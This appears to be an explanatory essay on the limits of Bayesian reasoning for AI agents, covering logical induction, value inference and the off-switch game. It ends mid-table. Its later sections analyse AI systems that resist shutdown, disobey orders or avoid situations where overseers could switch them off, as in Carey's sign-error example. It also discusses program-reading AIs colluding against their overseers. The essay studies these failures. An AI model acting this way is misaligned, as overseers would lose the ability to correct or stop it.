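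With reflective oracles, we can avoid Nachbar's result by giving up that condition. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program and a number *p* and reports whether the program has more than a *p* chance of printing 1. The program can itself consult the oracle, so we can write one that uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to print 1 or 0, and prints the less likely one. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. If it gives each answer half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and there is no contradiction.

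If all players have access to the same reflective oracle, they can reason about each other without simulating each other endlessly. Leike and colleagues construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for players with beliefs about the class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the earlier paper hadn't fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a proof. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round eventually show heads about half the time.

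This depends on exact ties, because a rational player tosses a coin only if both actions are equally good. The game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that tiny random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy such ties and prevent the players from learning to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the tie is exact.

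*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to remove the separation between the agent and its environment too. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well. Its choices can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas the standard game-theoretic answer is to defect. A prior that favours simplicity supports this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

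These results make realizability consistent, but only for agents with unlimited computing power and an oracle that no program can fully compute. A program can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it can't determine when the approximation is good enough. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still consider the problem open in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, because they want a class that is both general and natural. Either way, a learner that people could build has no guarantee that its rivals are among its hypotheses.

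### Inferring values from behaviour

A person's values, like the temperature of the room with the faulty thermometer, can't be observed directly, so a machine that infers them from behaviour needs a model of how people choose. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it often assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips.

Someone who drinks tea every morning may prefer tea and be good at getting what they want. But they would behave the same way if they preferred coffee and always made the worse choice, or if they had no preference and drank tea out of habit. We can't tell these hypotheses apart by watching them drink tea, however long we watch. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that favouring simple hypotheses doesn't solve this problem, because reversing both the person's values and their way of choosing makes the description hardly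 any longer.

Realistic errors are much smaller than this, but they can still mislead. Suppose someone is just willing to pay a one-off price of 50 for a benefit that lasts forever, and each day counts for 2% less to them than the day before. Receiving 1 every day is worth 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 to them, so the benefit must be worth 1 a day. A machine that assumed a discount of 1% would calculate that receiving 1 every day is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an error of one percentage point would halve its estimate of the benefit to 0.5 a day. It would then swap the benefit for something worth 0.6 a day, and the person would lose 0.4 every day.

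A missing hypothesis can also lead a machine to infer the reverse of what people prefer. Suppose people slightly prefer the second option on a list, but choose the first 51% of the time because it comes first. A machine with no hypothesis that list order affects choices will infer that they prefer the first option, and after 100,000 choices it will be almost certain. If it then maximizes their supposed utility, it will give them the first option every time.

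Some errors do no harm. In a common model, the odds of someone choosing A over B are e^(β(*U*(A) − *U*(B))), where β measures how reliably they choose what they like better. A machine that assumes half the true β will overestimate every difference in utility by a factor of two but still rank all the options correctly. So the kind of error can matter more than its size. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and how sensitive the inferred values are to them in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

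### Is a rich enough class approximately right?

Few statisticians believe their models are exactly true. They can still defend Bayesian learning by saying that a rich enough class of models will contain something close to the truth.

The coin predictor shows how well this can work. Suppose its hypotheses allow each toss to depend on the one before, and it uses Laplace's rule to estimate how often the last result repeats. When heads and tails alternate, it soon learns to expect a change. When the runs double in length, it gives a repeat a probability of 27/32 after 31 tosses and 99% after 1,023. None of its hypotheses includes the doubling pattern, and it still misses the first toss of every run, but it becomes a good predictor in both cases.

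The defence also has theoretical support. Jewson describes how the posterior can be justified as the best compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the data, without assuming that any hypothesis is true. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) calls proofs that Bayesian learning converges "frequentist licenses for Bayesian practices". Such proofs often assume that the average evidence for one hypothesis over another settles down as the data accumulate. Dai and colleagues avoid this assumption because the firm's data depend on its prices, which change with its beliefs.

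The defence is therefore strongest when the agent only has to predict, the world has a stable pattern, and some hypothesis captures the part that matters for the agent's decisions. It is much weaker against an opponent who can work out the agent's predictions and do the opposite.

Adding hypotheses can also make things worse, as when the regression learner had 100 variables instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen's diagnosis implies that adding every mixture of the existing hypotheses should help, because no mixture could then beat them all, but they consider this impractical for regression. Kosoy and Pathak point out that guarantees relative to the best strategy in a class are also hard to obtain for most kinds of learning. They work with hypotheses that describe the world only partly.

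When a machine infers human values, a richer class of hypotheses is more likely to contain the right theory of how people choose. But it will also contain more wrong theories that fit the same behaviour, including the one about the coffee lover who always chooses badly. Even if the right theory is in the class, the evidence can't distinguish it from these wrong ones, so the machine's conclusion about what people want depends on its prior.

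## What changes when an agent cannot see every logical consequence?

An agent can have the true theory of its world among its hypotheses and still not know what that theory predicts. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, but can work out their consequences only very roughly. An ideal Bayesian never has this problem because it is assumed to be logically omniscient, and much of the mathematics describing it depends on that assumption.

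### Betting on a digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between 0.6 for certain and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi. Calculating that digit is almost certainly infeasible. If there is no shortcut, it seems reasonable to value the digit at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

An ideal Bayesian has to be certain of every mathematical truth. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016), it must be at least as sure of the true value of a digit of pi as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Assigning a probability of one half to a claim about that digit therefore breaks the rules of probability whatever the digit is, and the theory offers no guidance except to calculate the digit.

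The Dutch book argument leads to the same demand. A bookmaker who knows the digit can sell the agent a bet that is certain to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this standard is implausibly strong, since anyone ignorant of a single theorem fails it.

Philosophers have tried to relax the demand that an agent see every logical consequence. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that an implication should constrain people's probabilities only once they know about it. In 1983 Daniel Garber treated claims such as "general relativity entails Mercury's drift" as separate sentences with no inner logical structure. Einstein could then be unsure of that sentence and conditionalize on it after doing the calculation. But Garber's agent still has to know all the truths of elementary logic, and neither proposal specifies how probable a claim should be before someone proves it.

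### How hard is it to update?

Conditionalizing can take too long even when it doesn't require working out mathematical facts such as remote digits of pi. A Bayesian network describes many uncertain quantities compactly by stating how each depends on a few others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also provide a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

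A puzzle might have 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a long list of conditions, such as "the first is yes or the ninth is no". A Bayesian network can represent this puzzle by setting each variable with a fair coin toss and then checking the conditions. The probability that all the conditions hold is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could calculate that probability could tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

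Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard too. A program that could always estimate them with an error below 1/2 could be used to solve the puzzle. We would first use it to estimate the probability that the first variable is yes, given that all the conditions hold. The estimate would be below 1/2 if yes is impossible and above 1/2 if yes is certain, so choosing the value it favours never rules out all the remaining solutions. We would then add that choice to the evidence and move to the next variable. After 1,000 estimates, we would have a solution if one exists.

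These results concern the worst case, and as Oesterheld and colleagues note, Bayesian updating is feasible when the environment is small or highly structured. Arithmetic as a whole is harder, because more computing power doesn't help. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that probabilities that respect every theorem of arithmetic are at best computable in the limit. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right number, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is. If the probabilities must also assign 1 to every arithmetical truth, whether or not it has a proof, the language of arithmetic can't even define them.

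One compromise is to start with a computable prior over mathematical claims and conditionalize on each proof as it arrives. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent's beliefs then swing wildly instead of approaching sensible estimates. The prior is again misspecified, because no computable hypothesis agrees with all of arithmetic. Other researchers still assume unlimited reasoning and add the reflective oracles that solve the grain of truth problem. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) uses one to build a universal predictor that can learn partial patterns, but an ordinary computer has no such oracle.

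### Taking the smaller note

Logical reasoning gets stranger when an agent reasons about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program that pays it. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

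Let P be the claim "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent does get $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

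This agent isn't logically omniscient, since its search has a limit. Limited reasoning doesn't remove the problem, although omniscience makes it unavoidable, because an omniscient agent that knows its own program knows what it will do. If the agent is redesigned to look for the shortest proofs first and treat both notes alike, it takes the $10 in this simple case. But if the program that pays it is replaced by an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may again be spurious, like the proof of P.

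Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Or suppose an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because of the damage, so it keeps going left and learns nothing about the right-hand path.

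Forcing the agent to try each action now and then gives it real evidence, provided it can't predict when it will experiment. Demski and Garrabrant think even this goes wrong in some cases. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its program. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so the agent would conclude from its experiments that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would never hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

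Demski and Garrabrant use the banknote problem to show that we have no good account of what it means to ask what would happen if an agent took an action it won't take. They don't expect intelligent machines to be confused by such a choice.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea behind the Dutch book argument but limited the bookmakers. Their theory, logical induction, works like a stock market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. The reasoner publishes new prices every day while a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. By day *n*, for example, the prover might have found every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

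A trader is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell based on all the prices so far. It must be efficiently computable, which here means its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A trader's holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to the claims that is consistent, by simple logic, with what the theorem prover has found so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains don't. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $4.50, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever.

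Traders can also profit from claims that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two claims is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1.

A logical inductor is a series of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce one. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and looks for prices at which this trader would buy or sell nothing.

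Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would always win. So the theory requires each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. If a new sentence of this kind appears every day, the prices of these sentences approach 50 cents.

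Most of a logical inductor's good properties hold because a trader could otherwise profit from its prices. If the price of a claim kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, for example, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. A logical inductor rules out such endless profit, so every price eventually settles. A similar argument shows that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

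The prices also become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For any particular input we can prove it by running the program, which might take centuries. The claim for input *n* is quick to write down, though, and a logical inductor's price for it on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

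Logical inductors are well calibrated, so about 30% of the claims they assign a probability near 30% should turn out to be true. If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the probability they assign to "the *n*th decimal digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

### Can the agent trust its own future reasoning?

Agents that plan ahead have to rely on conclusions they haven't reached yet. An agent that relies only on proof can't justify trusting those conclusions, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove that whatever it proves is true. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what ideal agents would be like, call this the Löbian obstacle. Logical induction avoids part of it by replacing proof with high confidence.

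*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that a logical inductor learns its own current prices, with an error that shrinks to zero. Its price today also approaches the average price it expects to set later, as an ideal Bayesian's probability would. A reasoner could have this second property without trusting its future judgment, for example if it gave a claim a probability of 1/2 while expecting to reject the claim if it is true and accept it if it is false.

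"Logical Induction" therefore proves a stronger property. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 70%, it gives the claim at least 70% now. An agent without this trust in its later probabilities might have a reason to refuse information. The property can't hold exactly, because of sentences such as "tomorrow's price for this sentence will be below 80 cents". Anyone who learned that tomorrow's price would be above 80 cents would know that the sentence was false, and would rightly disagree with that price. The theorem avoids this problem by slightly blurring the information that today's reasoner gets about tomorrow's prices.

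These are remarkable results to get from one condition, but they all concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. An agent can't use them to decide how to bet today on the 10^100th digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. It doesn't estimate whether a calculation is worth the computing resources it would use, or choose what to think about. It is also unclear whether a logical inductor would give a new theory credit for explaining old evidence, as Einstein did when general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

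A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. The heuristic estimators in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) are instead meant to reason deductively from the available arguments about a quantity. They build on a proposal by Christiano and others to treat two quantities as independent until someone offers an argument that they aren't.

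### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and turning it into a theory of action is hard. One could calculate expected utilities from the market's prices, but Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this fails because, as in the five-and-ten problem, the agent needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Making the agent sometimes act at random would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require this. Their own theory avoids the question of what would have happened.

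Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

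- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimates, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and on those tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a remote binary digit of pi and a guaranteed amount *x* that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends *x* and promises *x*. That promise is always kept, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true for any promise below 1/2. In the limit the agent's estimates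 are therefore at least 1/2 or *x*, whichever is higher, and by the first condition it has to earn that much. It must therefore learn to take the digit when *x* is below 1/2 and to take *x* when it is above, as with the 0.6, in almost every round.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up to an infinite amount over time, so it can bid again. The total allowance paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimate does too.

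The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable except in trivial cases, so such an agent can't be among its own hypotheses. This fits Kosoy's argument that an agent is always too complex for its own hypothesis class.

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, with the $5 worth 0.5 and the $10 worth 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. A spurious argument that the $10 is worthless can't interfere, because each hypothesis predicts a reward only for the option it recommends.

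The same method works on a problem that no deterministic, logically omniscient agent can solve. The first option pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would choose the first option would prefer the second, and if it knew it would choose the second, it would prefer the first. The bounded agent learns to choose the first option with a frequency that approaches 100%.

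The theory has serious limits as a guide to safe behaviour. The agent considers only the reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that continues to predict large rewards, which is fine for bets on pi but dangerous if a test does permanent damage.

### Cooperation between agents that predict each other

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which is game theorists' term for a result that allows a wide range of outcomes. When two of these agents play the same game repeatedly, each earns in the long run at least as much as it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will settle arbitrarily close to it.

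In the prisoner's dilemma, this means they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round, whereas some standard learning methods always end in defection. But the theorem also allows pairs that defect nearly all the time, so it doesn't imply that agents built separately will cooperate.

Agents that can read each other's programs can cooperate without repeated play. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof of up to *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. Andrew Critch and others proved in 2022 that for large enough *k*, both cooperate. Löb's theorem, which costs the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem, leads to cooperation here. If there is a short enough proof that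 the copies cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that there is such a proof.

This is one of the clearest cases of a result about ideal reasoners carrying over to limited ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies it, along with many other match-ups, using the proof checker Lean. The paper also settles an open question about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In the paper's proof system, making this swap throughout any proof gives an equally long proof of the swapped claim, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the system proves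 only true claims, so it never cooperates with a defector. DupocBot must therefore defect while CupodBot cooperates.

Other match-ups remain open because of the limit on proof length. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, so it cooperates with DupocBot because it finds no such proof. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof of at most *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols fails. If such a proof exists, the proof system can also prove in about *k* symbols that it contains no contradiction of about that length, and logicians don't know whether it can.

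DupocBot predicts its opponent crudely, because it either finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate or doesn't. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using a logical inductor to assign a probability to the claim that the opponent will cooperate, so that an agent could become more or less confident while still looking for a proof. The agent would still need a rule for acting on that probability.

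Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when programs know less about each other. They had eight programs play the prisoner's dilemma and let the more successful ones spread. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, or about 96% of them if the match-ups that depend on the open problem turn out the other way. Cooperation generally fell when the programs had less information. This kind of cooperation can be bad for alignment, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that can predict each other well enough to cooperate could also collude against the people overseeing them.

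## Will an AI that is uncertain about human values defer to humans?

Overseers need to be able to switch an AI system off, but a system that is sure of its goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and several colleagues proposed a remedy based on Bayesian reasoning: an AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences but is unsure what they are. When someone reaches for the off switch, the AI can treat this as evidence that its plan was bad, which gives it a reason not to interfere.

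### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small model. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both of them receive the same payoff:

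| | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot act |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 0 | *U* |
| Robot acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the robot act exactly when *U* is at least zero. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

Δ = min{ P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] }

The first quantity is the average benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch. If it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, it strictly prefers to wait.

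The human's decision has to depend on *U* for this to work. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting would give the robot a random mix of acting and shutting down, which can't be better than choosing the better of the two.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

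If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

### Why free information can't hurt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in a well-known form in 1967. Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts *f*. Choosing now is worth max E[*f*], the highest expected utility among them. If the agent first learns which of several mutually exclusive propositions *E* is true, its choice is worth

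Σ P(*E*) × max E[*f* | *E*]

Good's theorem is that the expected value of choosing after learning is never less than the value of choosing now. The agent could ignore what it learned and take the act it would have chosen without it. That would be worth as much as choosing now, because the act's expected utilities given each *E* average out to its original expected utility. Choosing the best act for each *E* is worth at least as much.

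The theorem assumes that learning is free and does not change the agent's options or preferences. It also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will conditionalize on whatever it learns.

The basic off-switch result needs less than this. If Alice's answers are always right and Rob always follows them, asking gives the same result as booking when she wants the hotel and as not booking when she doesn't. So asking is at least as good as either alternative in every case, whatever Rob's probabilities are, and even if Rob has no precise probabilities. The Bayesian assumptions matter when Alice's answers might be wrong.

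### What if Rob mishears?

Neth considers several ways an answer could mislead. Rob might hear "yes" as "no", or Alice might be lying, perhaps even to herself. Suppose each answer has the same probability ε of being wrong. In the first hotel case, Rob then gains only a share 1 − ε of the 18 it could have gained from welcome bookings, and loses a share ε of the 8 it could have lost from unwelcome ones.

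| Possible value of the hotel | Booking at once | Asking | Asking is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |

A confident Rob therefore won't defer to Alice if it expects even 2% of her answers to be wrong. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring means giving up the option of booking after Alice says no, as well as learning her answer. At an error rate of 2%, Rob still thinks there is about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel after she says no. She would gain 45 on average if she does and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking has an expected value of about 2.8. Hearing her answer does Rob no harm, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

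Sometimes the machine should overrule the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning is sound if its prior is reasonable. But the proposal was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down the right reward function, which they might be unable to do. If Rob's deference depends on its prior over Alice's preferences, designers have to get that prior right instead, which may be just as hard. An AI with a bad prior might, without asking, carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

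### People who make mistakes

People are more likely to make mistakes when two options are close in value than when one is a disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by letting the human's chance of approving rise smoothly with *U*. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how much the chance of approval rises for each extra unit of *U*. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 10, and the human judges its value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 20. Waiting raises the robot's expected payoff by about 1.7 if its uncertainty also has a standard deviation of 20, but lowers it by about 3 if that standard deviation is 2.

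Designers can make the robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior, and that the loss from extra uncertainty was especially large when the robot had many actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns a person's tastes from earlier choices, such as which of two risottos has a better amount of butter. They prove that if people make mistakes, a robot that is certain of a person's utilities never defers. If asking carries even a small penalty, such a robot won't defer to a perfectly rational person either.

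They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that approximated the full posterior in different ways all deferred in some cases and made fairly similar decisions. Deference therefore doesn't require perfect updating. But the simulations drew people's tastes from the kind of distribution that the robots' model assumed, so they didn't test whether robots with false assumptions would defer.

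People find some options hard to compare, either because they are too similar or because each is better in a different way. In these cases, Benavoli and colleagues treat the payoff from asking as a set of values. An uncertain robot's decision to defer can then depend on whether it judges that set by its lowest or highest value.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows how an AI can defer less to people if it ignores that they can't compare some options. Someone who is forced to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes people can compare any two options will interpret this as a mistake, and so will have less reason to trust the person's judgment. The standard theory here idealizes the human's preferences too much, rather than the AI's. Developers often force such choices when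 they collect preference data for language models, by asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they can't compare them.

### Machines that avoid information

Neth also considers agents that don't maximize expected utility, such as those that follow the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes. These agents evaluate an option by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much.

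Suppose the function squares the probability. An action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −3 to Alice, and her answers are right 90% of the time. If the agent defers to her, it has a 5% chance of −3, a 50% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of 1. An ordinary maximizer values this at 0.3 and asks. The risk-averse agent values it at

−3 + 0.95² × 3 + 0.45² × 1 = −0.09

so it would rather do nothing. Yet if it had already heard a "yes", it would value the action at −3 + 0.9² × 4 = 0.24 and go ahead. It avoids asking because the answer might mislead it. In this example it errs on the side of inaction, but if the action were the safe option and inaction the gamble, the same reasoning would lead it to act without asking. Some agents that use sets of probabilities avoid free information too.

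An expected utility maximizer may also have reason to avoid information if it doubts its own future reasoning. Exact conditionalization is often infeasible, and a machine that understands its own hardware will know that its updating could go wrong. In the second hotel case, suppose Rob has to interpret Alice's answer and then choose for itself. If there is more than a 1.2% chance that Rob will do the opposite of what her answer calls for, it does better to book at once than to ask her. Neth points out that for any such probability above zero, there is some decision for which the agent should refuse free information.

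Engineers could avoid this problem by making Alice's decision take effect automatically, however Rob updates, but that wouldn't prevent misleading answers. Neth argues that these are common enough to make failures of deference a practical concern, and that a single failure could do irreversible damage.

### A sign error in the reward

So far Rob's beliefs have been uncertain but not badly wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies an AI whose programmers have made a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximize a human's reward while learning what that reward is.

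In Carey's game, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and gives the AI an order. But there is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error, in which case the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The AI does not know that such an error is possible.

A faulty AI takes the risky action regardless of its orders, because even a payoff of 2 is better than 1. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the action loses 50. These losses lower the game's expected value by 2.5, while the other 95% of games can add at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the AI.

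A shutdown command helps if engineers hard-code the AI to obey it, but not if the AI can decide whether to obey, since a faulty AI expects to do more good by carrying on. With the hard-coded command, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. A working AI then produces a value of 1 and a faulty one produces 0, so if the AI has a 90% chance of working, the expected value is 0.9.

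The hard-coded AI still has a reason to avoid situations in which the human could give the command. If it can avoid them, the loss of 50 recurs. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly, so the AI achieves nothing. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but not if avoiding it would bring a small benefit, such as freeing the button's hardware for another use.

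An AI that gave some probability to a sign error could learn from a shutdown command. But its designers would have to anticipate every kind of mistake they might have made, including mistakes in the prior itself. This is the realizability problem again, and it is especially awkward here because a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has gone wrong. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component working rather than on the AI's whole model of human values being correct.

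### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human and a shared goal.

In one of their examples, a human wants an AI to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

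| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code earns −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it earns 2. Together they then earn 1 on average. They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, but their average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So in the best joint plan, the AI acts without asking half of the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

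Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. One might expect that giving the human more information would therefore increase deference, but it can have the opposite effect. In another version of the game, the computer has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
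| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

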